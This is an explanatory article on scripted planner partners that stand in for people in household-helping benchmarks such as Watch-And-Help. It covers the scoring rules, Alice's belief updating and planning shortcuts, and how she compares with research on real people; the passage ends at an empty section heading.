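# Scripted planner partners as stand-ins for people in household helping benchmarks

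## Why do household helping benchmarks use a simulated person?

A household helping benchmark is a fixed set of chores in simulated homes, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI programs built to assist someone. The program under test has no chores of its own. It scores well if it helps someone else in the home finish theirs sooner, such as laying the table or putting away the groceries. The benchmark therefore needs a person to help, and most benchmarks simulate one with a second program that moves an avatar around the home and, its designers hope, acts roughly as a person would. This makes the benchmark cheap to run, but it also means that a good score is, strictly speaking, a score for helping another program.

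In *Watch-And-Help*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark of this kind that several later projects have reused. It runs in VirtualHome-Social, a simulator of furnished apartments in which several agents can act at once. Alice is the person with the chore (later papers call her the main agent), and Bob is the AI helper. A hand-built planner that comes with the simulator usually plays Alice. It follows fixed rules, but its planning is partly random, so its actions differ from run to run. A real user can also play Alice through a web interface.

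### The task

Each task has a Watch stage and a Help stage. In the Watch stage, the helper gets one recording of Alice doing a chore alone and has to infer her goal. In the Help stage, the simulator puts them both in a different apartment, with the objects in new places, and they work towards the same goal at the same time. The helper has access to the true goal during training, but only to the recording during testing.

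A goal is a list of goal predicates, each giving a required fact about the final state and a count. For example, `ON(plate, dinnertable): 2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable): 1` means that two plates and one wine glass must be on the dinner table. Any plates will do, but a planner has to choose particular ones, and a predicate about particular objects, such as plate 12 on table 31, is called a subgoal. Each goal has two to eight predicates, from 30 types that cover five activities: laying the table, putting groceries in the fridge, preparing a simple meal, washing dishes, and reading a book with a snack or a drink. Alice's tastes are represented only in these lists, so one goal includes water glasses and another includes wine glasses.

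Partial observability makes the chores slow. An agent sees only the objects in its own room, and not those in closed containers, so it may have to open several cabinets before it finds a fork. It can walk at most one metre per step, and it has an average of 167 possible actions. An episode ends when every predicate in Alice's goal holds, or after 250 steps, which counts as a failure.

The benchmark has 1,011 training tasks and two test sets of 100 tasks each. Each goal in the first test set stays within one activity, while those in the second mix two, such as groceries and dishes. The test goals combine predicates in ways that do not occur in training, and two of the simulator's seven apartments appear only in the Help stage of the test sets. Puig and colleagues trained a neural network to infer the goal from the recording, with one classifier per predicate type to estimate how many of that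 type the goal includes. On the first test set, the network's precision (the share of its predicted predicates that are correct) is 0.85 and its recall (the share of the true predicates that it finds) is 0.96. On the second, these fall to 0.68 and 0.64, so a helper that relies on the network often starts the Help stage with a partly wrong goal.

### How a helper scores

The success rate is the share of episodes in which all the predicates hold within 250 steps. Speedup compares two episode lengths:

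speedup = (steps Alice needs alone ÷ steps needed with the helper) − 1

The formula printed in the Watch-And-Help paper has a subscript error. *NOPA* (2023), which presents a version of the task where the helper infers the goal while helping, gives the formula without the error.

A third measure, the cumulative reward, combines speed and success in one number. Each step subtracts 0.004 and reaching the goal adds 1, so a success in T steps scores 1 − 0.004T. A failure uses all 250 steps, so it scores −1.

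Suppose Alice takes 120 steps to lay a table alone and 80 with a helper. The speedup is 120/80 − 1 = 0.5, and the reward rises from 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 to 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. If the helper gets in her way and the job takes 160 steps, the speedup is −0.25 and the reward is 0.36. If they never finish, the reward is −1, a full point below the 0 they would get for finishing on the last allowed step. In an average over many tasks, a few failures can outweigh a lot of saved steps.

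### Four helpers

Puig and colleagues tested a range of helpers, four of which are relevant to how well Alice stands in for a person. Each of the four has an upper level that picks the next subgoal and a lower level that finds the actions to achieve it.

| Helper | Goal it works toward | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP | Inferred from the recording | Monte Carlo tree search | Regression planning |
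| Hybrid | Inferred from the recording | Learned policy | Regression planning |
| HP-RG | A random goal | Monte Carlo tree search | Regression planning |
| HP-TG | Alice's true goal | Monte Carlo tree search | Regression planning |

Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible sequences and favours those that scored well. Regression planning works backward from the goal state to an action that is available now. HP (hierarchical planner) is the same planner the scripted Alice uses, but with its own view of the home and its own belief, a probability distribution over where each unseen object might be. So when HP helps the scripted Alice, two copies of nearly the same program work together.

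Hybrid replaces the upper level with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy received a reward of 2 whenever either agent satisfied a goal predicate and a penalty of 0.1 at every step. It trained first alone and then alongside the scripted Alice, and was given the true goal throughout.

HP-RG and HP-TG serve as comparisons. HP-RG is a capable helper with the wrong idea of what Alice wants, and it hinders her by often undoing her work. Puig and colleagues found conflicts of this kind in 40% of episodes. HP-TG was the best helper apart from those that could see the whole home. It knows Alice's goal, while HP has to infer it. HP-TG also uses Alice's plan to drop from its own list the subgoal she is about to pursue. The performance gap between HP-TG and HP therefore reflects both differences.

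HP's result on the second test set shows why one should read success and speedup together. The scripted Alice finished 95.4% of those tasks alone. With HP's help, the work went faster on average, with a speedup of 0.21, but the success rate fell to 88.6%.

### Why not use real people throughout?

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023), which presents a later simulator for robots and people in homes, lists four difficulties with training and testing on real hardware with real people: safety, scale, cost, and setting up a standard procedure. The last three also apply to Watch-And-Help, but safety does not, because a person playing Alice clicks on objects and menus on a screen.

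Scale is the easiest reason to quantify. Puig and colleagues ran every Watch-And-Help test task five times with different random seeds, which makes 500 episodes per helper for each test set. The simulator runs ten actions a second in a single process, so 500 episodes would take about three and a half hours even if they all reached the 250-step limit, plus any extra computing time the helper needs. The same team's study with real users had 12 participants and 90 trials, shared among three helpers. The team recommends training and large-scale testing with the scripted Alice, followed by a smaller test with people, and calls the combination "both scalable and comprehensive". Whether it is comprehensive depends on how closely Alice behaves like the people it replaces.

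Training needs far more episodes than testing. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. In one of their five kitchens, the AI cook trained with a simulated human partner from the start. The schedule for phasing out its beginner's rewards ran to four million steps, or 10,000 games of 400 steps. They had 12 usable recordings of people playing together in that kitchen, and no pool of volunteers would have played the rest. Watch-And-Help's largest training figure is poor evidence of the need for a stand-in. One helper learned both of its levels, and the lower level alone took 126,000 episodes, but those ran without Alice.

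A scripted partner also makes results easier to repeat. Two laboratories that test their helpers with the scripted Alice use the same rules for her behavior, so a difference in scores comes from the helpers or from chance. People vary, learn as they go, and do not always do what the experimenter intended. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games from their user study. In many games the players had mostly stopped cooking and were watching the AI cook or getting in its way, perhaps to see where it would fail.

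These are good reasons to use a stand-in, but they don't determine which one to use, since a benchmark can be perfectly repeatable and still reward the wrong kind of help.

### Planners, learned policies and language models

Alice could learn from recordings of people instead of being built by hand, but Puig and colleagues rejected this option. Citing the Overcooked work, they argue that policies that imitate people would not reliably complete complex tasks in homes where much is out of sight. This is their judgement, as they report no test of an Alice trained this way.

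It was probably a sound judgement at the time. Carroll and colleagues used behaviour cloning, which fits a model to predict a person's action from the state of the game. Their kitchens are tiny, a player has six actions, and nothing is out of sight. Even so, the clones sometimes got stuck repeating an action, such as walking into each other, until the team added a rule that made a stuck clone move at random. In two of the five kitchens, the clones also played clearly worse than the average person. A cloned Alice would have faced many more possible actions, closed cupboards, and apartments she had never been in.

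More recent evidence suggests that using a simulated person has a drawback, because the simulation can behave unlike real people. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models of a human player in a Minecraft game where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. After ten minutes alone, real players had completed 80% of the house. The clone, a model trained to imitate people, that predicted them best had completed 41%, because its small errors piled up. Two models trained only to build as efficiently as possible had completed 99% and 100%, but they predicted people's actions poorly. Their cross entropy, a penalty that grows when a model gives low probability to what a person actually did, was 12.23 and 6.85, against 1.89 for the clone. A mixture, in which tree search starts from the clone's guesses, completed 75% of the house and had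 a cross entropy of 1.98.

We can't assume these figures hold for the scripted Alice, because she wasn't trained with rewards, her search is limited, and she has to look for things. The clones were also based on only 18 recorded episodes from five people. But the trade-off still applies to her, because her designers needed somebody who would reliably get the dishes done, and a model can do that without choosing the actions a person would.

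A planner takes a goal from the benchmark and computes how to reach it. *NOPA* kept the scripted Alice's planner for its main agent, and *GOMA* (2024) used that planner's tree search for a simulated person who also asks for help and answers the assistant's questions. A policy learned from recordings of people, like the Overcooked clones, does not plan from an explicit goal. It reproduces people's habits, including inefficient ones, and becomes unreliable in situations that the recordings do not cover.

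Language models are the newest kind of stand-in, and unlike the other two, they supply a reason for the chore. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, the profile of an invented person with a job, preferences and habits. For each hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., the model generates an intention that fits the profile and breaks it into tasks, which an avatar acts out. One of the two settings is an open-ended variant of Watch-And-Help. Each intention becomes three pick-and-place tasks, and the robot watches the first and has to infer the other two. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows the same protocol, with ten simulated people in five household scenes, to test a robot that can ask a question before it acts.

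These simulated people have routines that a robot can learn over several days, whereas the scripted Alice has one goal per episode and no history beyond the recording. COOPERA is also easier in one respect, because the simulated person and the robot both know where everything is and don't have to search. Searching takes up much of a Watch-And-Help episode, and shortening it is one of the main ways a helper can save Alice time.

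## How does the scripted Alice decide what to do?

At every step of an episode, the scripted Alice makes a new plan and carries out only its first action. She looks at what is in view, updates her belief about everything else, guesses one complete arrangement of the home that fits the belief, and works out how to reach her goal if the guess is right. Puig and colleagues describe this procedure in an appendix to the Watch-And-Help paper. They say she has "bounded rationality", which usually means making sensible decisions with limited time, knowledge and computing power. Whether her limits are like a person's depends on which part of the procedure causes a mistake.

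### What she sees and what she believes

At the start of each step, the simulator sends Alice a list of the objects she can see. Each entry gives the object's class, its state, where it is in relation to other objects, and an identifying number that stays the same throughout the episode. She doesn't have to recognise objects from an image, so she never mistakes a water glass for a wine glass, and the number lets her tell when she sees the same plate again.

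Alice's belief covers where objects she can't see might be. She starts with a correct list of the objects in the home, but not their locations. This gives her an advantage over a person, who may search for a lemon that somebody has already eaten. However, before she has seen anything, her belief gives every possible location of an object the same probability, which puts her at a disadvantage. In the slides for their conference talk, Puig and colleagues use the example of a wine glass that could be in a drawer, in the fridge, on the counter or in a cabinet, and most people would give the fridge less than a one-in-four chance.

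Each new observation then narrows the belief. In the slides, Alice sees an open cabinet that holds an apple but no wine glass. The apple's location is now certain. For the wine glass, the cabinet drops to zero and the remaining places go up in proportion:

new probability = old probability ÷ (1 − total probability of the places ruled out)

Alice keeps believing what she has seen until she sees otherwise. In another of the team's examples, the helper takes an apple from a cabinet without her noticing, and she goes back to the cabinet to fetch it.

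### An example with five containers

Suppose Alice needs a wine glass, and the only one in the home is in one of five closed containers. (The figures are invented.) Each container starts with a 0.2 probability of holding the glass. If the glass isn't in the first one she opens, the probability for each of the other four rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. She has no reason to prefer any of them, so she searches in random order and is equally likely to find the glass on any of the five openings. On average she opens (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 5 = 3 containers.

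A person who knows kitchens might give the cabinet above the sink a probability of 0.7 and the other four 0.075 each. If those probabilities are right, the person opens that cabinet first and needs

0.7 × 1 + 0.075 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 1.75

containers on average, a little over half as many as Alice.

Knowing where people keep things in real kitchens helps a player only to the extent that the simulator places objects in similar locations. If the glass were equally likely to be in any of the five cabinets, the person would open 3 on average, just as Alice does, whichever cabinet they tried first. Puig and colleagues randomised the starting state of each home, and they chart how often each object starts in each place. Alice doesn't use these frequencies. She could be given the frequencies from the training apartments, or a language model's estimates of where people keep their glasses, as her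 starting probabilities without changing the rest of the planner.

### Guessing one complete home

The planner needs a home in which every object has a definite location. A belief module supplies one by randomly drawing a location for each unseen object, using the probabilities in Alice's belief. One draw might put the forks in a kitchen drawer, the wine glass in the fridge and the apple in a bedroom cabinet. Alice then plans as if those locations were correct.

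At the next step she keeps the guess and changes only what she has found to be wrong. If the guess had the apple in the fridge and she sees that the fridge is empty, the module draws a new location for the apple and leaves the forks where they were. Puig and colleagues give consistency between steps as the reason. If she drew a new guess at every step and a glass was equally likely to be in the kitchen or the bedroom, she would change direction about half the time and could spend much of the episode walking back and forth between the two rooms.

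Drawing at random would lengthen Alice's search even without the uniform belief. If she had the well-informed belief from the example and nothing else changed, she would begin with the likely cabinet in 70% of episodes and with an unlikely container in the other 30%, whereas the person always begins with the likely cabinet. She would average 1.99 containers.

That figure is the expected number of wasted openings, plus 1 for opening the container that holds the glass. For any two containers with probabilities p and q, the chance that the glass is in one and Alice opens the other first is 2pq ÷ (p + q). The four pairs that include the likely cabinet contribute about 0.135 each, and the six other pairs contribute 0.075 each. In this example, a better starting belief would close about four fifths of the gap between Alice's 3 openings and the person's 1.75, and the random draw accounts for the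 rest.

### From the guess to an action

The upper level of the planner then lists the subgoals that Alice has yet to achieve and that are possible in the guessed home. If she still needs two plates on the dinner table, and the guessed home contains plates 12 and 52 and table 31, the list is `ON(12, 31)` and `ON(52, 31)`.

Monte Carlo tree search then looks for a good order for the subgoals by trying different sequences in the guessed home.

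The lower level works backward from a chosen subgoal to an action Alice can take now. For example, the subgoal might be to put plate 12 on the table when, according to the guess, the plate is in a closed cabinet in the next room. To put the plate on the table, Alice must be holding it and standing at the table. To be holding it, she must have grabbed it, which requires an open cabinet within reach. To open the cabinet, she must be next to it, and to get there she must walk. She can walk towards the cabinet now, so the regression stops there and walking is her action for this step.

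The planner is split into two levels to keep the search small, since ordering a handful of subgoals is much easier than searching over single actions. With 167 possible actions at an average step, three actions in a row allow about 4.7 million combinations, and fetching one plate can take far more than three. Puig and colleagues add that most actions have strict preconditions and that rewards are rare, so a search over single actions would seldom find anything useful.

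The saving makes the plans worse. The team notes that helpers built this way do not plan their paths in detail, so they take inefficient routes and sometimes block Alice by accident. Alice uses the same planner, so she should have the same weakness. The description of the lower level also suggests that she plans for one object at a time. A person laying a table might carry both plates in one trip, but a plan for plate 12 alone would not normally include plate 52.

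Once Alice has chosen an action, she and the helper act at the same time. At the next step, she gets a new observation, updates her belief with anything the helper has moved within her view, and plans again. Each round of planning takes 0.05 seconds on average, so an episode that runs to the 250-step limit requires about 12.5 seconds of planning.

### Closing cabinets

Alice's habit of shutting doors does not come from planning towards her goal. Closing a door takes a step, and no goal in the paper's list of goal predicates requires it, so a planner designed to finish quickly would leave cabinets open around the apartment.

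Puig and colleagues therefore added a rule to the upper level. Alice closes a container when she finds nothing she needs in it, or when she has taken out or put in everything her goal requires. They wanted her to leave doors open only while she is using what is behind them, as people usually do at home. They report that the rule made her overall behaviour more like a person's, but they give no measurement. Their slides instead list a closed dishwasher or a closed fridge among the predicates of the goal itself.

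The rule means a poor guess wastes more steps. In the example with five containers, Alice closes every container she opens, including the last one after taking the glass, so her 3 openings become 6 steps. The person's 1.75 openings would become 3.5 steps if they also closed every container. The difference doubles from 1.25 steps to 2.5, not counting any walking.

### How hard does she search?

The appendix lists three settings that control the quality of Alice's search: the number of simulations, the maximum length of a rollout (the simulated steps the search uses to judge a choice), and the exploration coefficients, which set how readily the search explores options it has rarely tried. It gives no values for them.

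The instructions that Puig and colleagues published with their code do not give the settings for Alice's search. The only search setting in them is `num_steps_mcts`, which is 24 in the first stage of training, 50 in the second and 40 in testing. It appears only in commands for Hybrid, the helper with a learned upper level. The command that runs Alice alone sets no options, so her search depends on the values in the scripts. The instructions also require a specific branch of the simulator's code and version 2.2.0 of the simulator itself.

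A laboratory that runs the released code unchanged should get the same Alice as everyone else. One that rebuilds her from the paper would have to choose its own numbers, and its Alice could be noticeably quicker or slower. That choice would affect every helper's score, because speedup compares episodes with the helper to episodes in which Alice works alone.

### Planning as if the guess were true

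Nothing is unknown in the guessed home, so Alice has no reason to explore it. As Puig and colleagues describe the planner, she opens a cabinet to get something she guesses is inside or to put something in it, never just to see what it contains. She still learns a great deal, but only as a by-product of acting on her guesses.

This can add many steps to her search. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the glass is equally likely to be in a cupboard right beside her or a bedroom cabinet ten steps away, and that opening either takes one step. If she tries the cupboard first, she finds the glass after 1 step or after 12, for an average of 6.5. If she tries the bedroom first, she finds it after 11 steps or after 22, for an average of 16.5. She should therefore try the cupboard first, but she does so only when the draw happens to put the glass there. In the other half of cases she goes to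 the bedroom first, because in the home she is planning for, the cupboard holds no glass and opening it would waste a step. Across both cases, she averages 11.5 steps.

This error would remain even if the uniform belief were correct. Both places really are equally likely in the example, and Alice's mistake is to ignore how little effort it takes to check one of them. Distance affects how she compares plans inside the guessed home, but not which home she guesses.

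Replacing an uncertain problem with a certain one is a common shortcut in planning research. Course material from MIT calls it "determinized planning" and applies it to a robot that has to reach a patient and take them to hospital while a fire spreads. At each planning step, the method searches for the path with the lowest total weight, and the weights retain some of the uncertainty. Entering a square adds c − log(1 − P), where c is a small constant and P is the probability that the square will be on fire, so the chosen path tends to avoid likely fires. Alice's guess retains none of the uncertainty, because once a location is drawn, her planner treats it the same way whether its probability was 0.7 or 0.075.

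A fuller treatment models the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the true state is hidden and each action both changes the world and produces an observation. POMCP, a tree search for such problems, draws a new possible state from the belief for every simulation, so a single search covers many possible homes. *Project 5*, a University of Washington assignment in which students program a Pac-Man agent, explains that POMCP's tree branches on histories of what the agent has done and seen, while an ordinary search tree branches on states of the world. This allows a plan with an "if" in it, such as opening the cupboard, taking the glass if it is there, and going to the bedroom if it is not. POMCP can find that this plan is better than walking straight to the bedroom. Alice's planner cannot represent such a plan.

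More computing time would not fix this. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2018) studied tree search for problems in which observations can take a continuous range of values. They proved that with a common extension of the method, the beliefs inside the search tree shrink to a single sampled state, and the search settles on a suboptimal policy however long it runs. Their own algorithms avoid the problem by keeping a weighted set of samples. The proof does not strictly apply to Alice's planner, which uses a different algorithm, but her planner starts with a single sampled state, the condition that caused the failure.

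This limits how much the search settings can help her. Puig and colleagues say that changing those settings tunes how close her plans come to the optimum, but that is true only of the plan for the guessed home. With ten times as many simulations, she would find a better order for fetching the things on her list but would still walk past the cupboard.

An agent can also seek information directly. *Align While Search* (2026) presents one that chooses actions by their expected information gain, or how much each is likely to reduce the uncertainty in the agent's belief. It would open the cupboard to find out what is inside. It would probably search better than Alice, but it might not behave any more like a person, since people don't gather information optimally either.

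The shortcut is tolerable because Alice replans at every step. She drops a wrong guess as soon as she sees that it is wrong, and she corrects her plan at once if an object comes into view on the way. She still wastes any walking she did because of the wrong guess.

### Does "bounded rationality" describe her mistakes?

Puig and colleagues attribute Alice's bounded rationality to the two-level planner, which quickly finds plans that are reasonably efficient but not the best possible. This explanation fits some of her mistakes well. If she fetches things in a clumsy order, or drops one subgoal for another that is hardly better, the likely cause is a short, partly random search. More simulations should make such mistakes rarer. Like Alice, people settle for a decent order of doing things without working out the best one.

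Bounded rationality fits her search for objects less well. When Alice looks for a wine glass in the fridge, she lacks knowledge that almost any adult has, and more time to think would not supply it. Bounded rationality in the broad sense can include ignorance, but this particular ignorance is not a human limit. Her long walk to the bedroom comes instead from treating one guess as fact.

In *NOPA*, the main agent uses the same planner, but both agents can see everything in the home. The main agent has no need to guess locations and can't hold false beliefs about them, so its poor plans come mainly from limited search. The helper also uses the planner to predict what a person with a given goal will do next, and the level of rationality in those predictions depends on the number of simulations and the length of the rollouts. "Level of rationality" there refers to how thoroughly the planner searches.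 In Watch-And-Help, the term also covers the uniform belief and the single guess, which the number of simulations and rollout length do not affect.

People who watched recordings of Alice working alone wrote that human players avoided looking in unlikely places and went back and forth between rooms less, while Alice occasionally searched the rooms in a counter-intuitive order. Puig and colleagues attribute this to her bounded rationality and the randomness in her plans. Her uniform belief probably contributes too, because a search that ignores where people keep things will look odd however well the rest of the planner works.

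Research on how people search gives some idea of which errors they do make. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) reports on people navigating mazes under different kinds of uncertainty. When they did not know which of several destinations was the right one, most went to the nearest and then to the next nearest, which Alice does not do in the example with the cupboard and the bedroom. When they could not see the maze, they usually headed straight for the goal, and in one maze this took almost all of them into the same dead end. This is somewhat like Alice acting on a guess as if it were true, except that nearly all the participants made the same guess, while Alice's depends on a random draw.

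People can search inefficiently even when a uniform belief is correct. In *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025), participants searched mazes for a hidden exit after learning that it could be under any hidden tile, so they started in much the same position as Alice. The researchers model them as dividing a maze into fragments and planning the search of each fragment, which can miss the shortest overall search path. A person who searches a home this way finishes the kitchen before trying the bedroom, even if a shorter route exists, whereas Alice's successive guesses can send her from the kitchen to the bedroom and back.

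People also seem to simplify problems differently from Alice. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) tests a model in which a person planning a route through a maze represents only some of the obstacles. The researchers checked the model against several signs of attention, including which obstacles people moved the mouse over and which they later remembered. Alice's guessed home has a definite place for every object in the apartment, including those irrelevant to her chore. She makes planning manageable by ignoring her uncertainty about where the objects are.

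Alice also differs from people in how much effort she puts into planning. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (2020) proposes that people decide how much planning a situation deserves before they start planning. To test this, the researchers gave participants 50 mazes and compared the time they took before the first move with predictions from their model and from A*, a standard route-finding method that does not adjust its effort in this way. Alice's search settings are fixed in advance, and nothing in the published description would make her think longer about a difficult choice than about an obvious one.

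These experiments used mazes on a screen, and the participants in the hidden-exit study earned nothing extra for doing well, so we can't use the results to estimate how often someone would open the wrong cabinet at home. The results do suggest that human shortcuts have a pattern. A helper could learn, for example, that a person will finish one room before starting the next, and go to the other room itself. It could learn much less from choices drawn at random.

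Alice's ignorance also affects which actions help her. Puig and colleagues found that even a helper taking random actions could sometimes speed her up, mainly by opening containers, which showed her what was inside. A person who goes to the right cabinet first would gain less from that.

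## Does the scripted Alice adapt to a helper as people do?

The scripted Alice reacts to changes a helper makes in the home but does not adapt to the helper itself. If she sees the helper put a plate on the dinner table, she stops looking for that plate. If it keeps taking a wine glass off the table, she keeps putting the glass back. Real players who met a helper like that realised it had the wrong idea and changed their own plans, which the scripted Alice cannot do.

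### Reacting to the home or to the helper

Partner adaptation means changing one's plan because of what one expects the other agent to do, beyond reacting to objects it has already moved. Leaving chance aside, the scripted Alice's next action depends on two things:

action = f(belief about the home, goal)

A person who works beside someone can use a third:

action = f(belief about the home, goal, expectations about the partner)

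Alice's belief, as Puig and colleagues describe it, includes no estimate of the helper's goal, and the helper's past actions affect her belief only through where the objects ended up. If her goal and belief are the same, she plans the same way whether the wine glass has been in the dishwasher from the start or the helper has just put it there for the fourth time.

Alice never waits for the helper to finish something, never leaves a job for it, and never gives up a job because the helper has started on the same one. If the helper picks up the plate she is walking towards, she may turn round and fetch a fork instead. This can look like giving way, but she does it only because the plate has moved.

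Any coordination therefore has to come from the helper. HP-TG provides some by using Alice's plan to avoid her next subgoal. HP does not use her plan, so when it helps the scripted Alice, neither planner adjusts to the other. HP-TG's method would not transfer directly to a real person, because a program cannot look up a person's plan.

One-way coordination can also divide the work badly. Suppose two plates are still missing, one on a sideboard and one in a bedroom, and both agents know where they are. Alice is 5 steps from the sideboard and 6 steps from the bedroom, in opposite directions. The helper is 4 steps from the sideboard and 15 from the bedroom. (These figures are invented, and they count only the walking needed until somebody has reached each plate.)

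| Who adapts | What happens | Steps until both plates are in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Both go to the sideboard; the helper gets there first and Alice turns back | 14 |
| Only the helper | Alice takes the sideboard plate and the helper walks to the bedroom | 15 |
| Only Alice | She leaves the sideboard plate to the helper and goes to the bedroom | 6 |

The helper saves no time by deferring to Alice here, because she takes a plate that she should have left for the helper. For the fast solution, Alice has to expect the helper to take the nearer plate.

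### The wine glass

The clearest case in Watch-And-Help where a person would adapt involves HP-RG, the helper that works towards a random goal. Alice's goal requires a wine glass on the dinner table, while the helper's goal requires the same glass in the dishwasher. The scripted Alice puts it on the table, the helper moves it to the dishwasher, and she fetches it again. Each time the helper moves the glass, it returns to her list of unfinished subgoals, and nothing in her belief marks that subgoal as unachievable. The helper runs nearly the same planner, so it also keeps moving the glass back.

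A real player in the same situation left the glass alone, put everything else on the table and came back to the glass at the end. This worked because an episode ends as soon as all of Alice's predicates hold, so the glass only has to be on the table for one step once everything else is there.

Suppose, for illustration, that Alice takes 8 steps to bring the glass to the table, the helper takes 8 steps to take it back, and her other three objects take 20 steps each. If she goes after the glass every time, she completes 15 rounds of 16 steps before the 250-step limit, never fetches the other objects, and scores −1. A player who leaves the glass until last needs 60 + 8 = 68 steps and scores 1 − 0.272 = 0.728. Even a player who wastes two rounds before noticing the problem finishes in 100 steps and scores 0.6.

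The loop can also last only while another object is missing. If the glass were the last object on her list, the stopping rule would count Alice as successful as soon as she put it down. She fails only if she keeps choosing the glass over her other subgoals, which may happen because she knows where it is and would have to search for the rest. Her planning is partly random, so she should sometimes pick another object by chance and escape the loop.

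Postponing is less reliable when there are two disputed glasses, since the player has to get the second one onto the table before the helper removes the first. It also relies on the episode ending when the last item is in place. In a real home, the helper could take the glass away again before dinner, and a person would probably tell it to leave the glass alone. The simulator can pass messages between agents, but Puig and colleagues left direct communication for future work.

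They attribute real players' higher success rate with HP-RG to this kind of adaptation. The difference was statistically significant. They illustrate it with one episode but do not report how many of the 12 players adapted this way, so we know people can escape the loop but not how reliably.

A player who postpones corrections also gives the helper different evidence about the goal. Puig and colleagues suggest that a better helper would revise its idea of the goal when Alice corrects a mistake. The scripted Alice suits such a helper because she keeps correcting the same mistake. But the real player left the glass in the dishwasher until the end, so a helper that treats no correction as approval would become more confident in the wrong goal.

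### How often do their goals conflict?

With HP-RG, the conflict rate was 40% overall but 65% when Alice was putting away groceries or preparing a meal. If the five activities were equally common, the rate for the other three would average about 23%.

Puig and colleagues' list of goal predicates suggests a reason for the difference, though they do not explain it themselves. All seven foods and drinks that can go in the fridge in a grocery task can also go on the dinner table in a meal task. Five of them can also go on the coffee table, as snacks or drinks for someone reading. Plates, forks and glasses can go only on the dinner table or in the dishwasher. A helper with a random goal is therefore more likely to have the wrong destination for a pudding than for a plate.

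A random goal is an extreme case, but HP also often has a partly wrong goal in tasks that mix two activities. Puig and colleagues attribute its weaker performance there to poorer goal recognition. Some of the failures may also come from loops that a person would have broken. The study with real users cannot show whether they do, because its 30 tasks came from the five single activities.

### How a helper changes what Alice believes

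A helper can also save Alice time without touching anything she needs. When it opens a cabinet in the room she is in, she sees the contents and updates her belief. In the earlier example with five closed containers, she has to open an average of three to find the wine glass. If the helper opens two that don't hold it, three remain, and she has to open an average of (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2. If the helper opens the right one, she can go straight to the glass.

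Alice's habit of closing doors could cancel the smaller benefit. Her search falls from 6 steps to 4 when closing is counted. But the published description doesn't limit the habit to containers she opened herself, and if she also closes the two the helper opened, her search takes 6 steps again.

Alice learns nothing when the helper opens and closes a cabinet while she is in another room. This may be one reason why a helper that acts at random doesn't reliably benefit her. Across the 100 tasks, Puig and colleagues found no significant difference between having such a helper and working alone (p = 0.17).

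The helper can also give Alice a false belief, even by doing something useful. In the earlier example, the helper takes an apple from a cabinet without her noticing. Suppose it then puts the apple in the fridge, where her goal requires it, and shuts the door. The subgoal stays on her list, and if other unfinished subgoals keep the episode going, she may go back to the cabinet to look for the apple.

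Alice cannot use the updating rule from the previous section to decide where to look next. She was certain that the apple was in the cabinet, so every other place had a probability of zero, and the rule gives 0 ÷ 0 when the apple is not there. The planner must have some way to spread the probability over the other places, but Puig and colleagues do not describe it. They also do not describe any link between the missing apple and the helper.

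People also form false beliefs when somebody moves things without their knowledge, but they can recover faster because they know that apples don't move by themselves. A person who had asked for help with the groceries would probably look in the fridge next.

### When do people give way?

The wine-glass case comes from a household task in a simulated home. The other experiments on how people adjust to a partner used simpler tasks, such as carrying a table or moving a ball across a screen. They better show what people tend to do, but we can't use their percentages to estimate how often someone would give way in a kitchen.

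*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) studies a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot can go through facing the door, which gives its sensor a clear view, or facing away from it. The person may prefer the second, worse option because they do not know about the sensor. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it does not move.

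The researchers define a person's adaptability, α, as the probability that they switch to the robot's strategy after a disagreement. Otherwise, they keep their own. Someone with α = 0.75 has a 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 chance of keeping their own strategy through two disagreements, and someone with α = 0 never switches. The robot starts without knowing α and estimates it by disagreeing and observing what the person does. In one simulated run with α = 0, the robot inferred this after two steps and switched to the person's strategy.

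In an online experiment, 69 people directed the carrying task through video clips. They were significantly more likely to adapt to this robot than to one trained to follow their preferences, and they trusted it more than one that always insisted on the best strategy. In a follow-up with 58 people, those who had not adapted when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when they met a robot in a corridor. This suggests willingness to give way is partly a stable trait. If so, a single set of rules for Alice would misrepresent many people even if it were right on average.

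However, an experiment with 43 people did not support the researchers' expectation that, over repeated trials, people who had not adapted would trust the robot more and then become more willing to follow it.

In a related experiment from *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), by Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 51 people used a joystick to express their preferences to a robot arm that was clearing a table. The robot had complete control over what happened, so one designed purely to do the task well could have ignored the joystick. The researchers therefore penalised the robot for every step on which it appeared to be pursuing a different goal from the person. The robot then steered adaptable people towards the better choice and complied with stubborn ones. Teams did better than when the robot always followed the person's preference, and trust stayed high. *Mathematical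 Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), which summarises this line of work, attributes the advantage to the large number of users who adapted.

In the wine-glass conflict, the scripted Alice is like a person with α = 0. The comparison is imperfect because the robot in these experiments knows a better way to do the task, whereas Alice's goal in Watch-And-Help is correct by definition, so she would gain nothing by adopting the helper's plan for the glass. The real player kept the goal but changed the order of the work, which this model of adaptability leaves out. Setting α above zero would therefore not by itself make the scripted Alice behave like that player.

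More recent work also lets the balance between leading and following change during a task. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025) model the person's stubbornness as varying over time. The robot leads until the person's preferred path conflicts with its own and the person's stubbornness passes a threshold, and then it follows. They collected feedback from 20 people but showed that performance improved only in simulations, with a stand-in for the person.

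### How do people divide the work?

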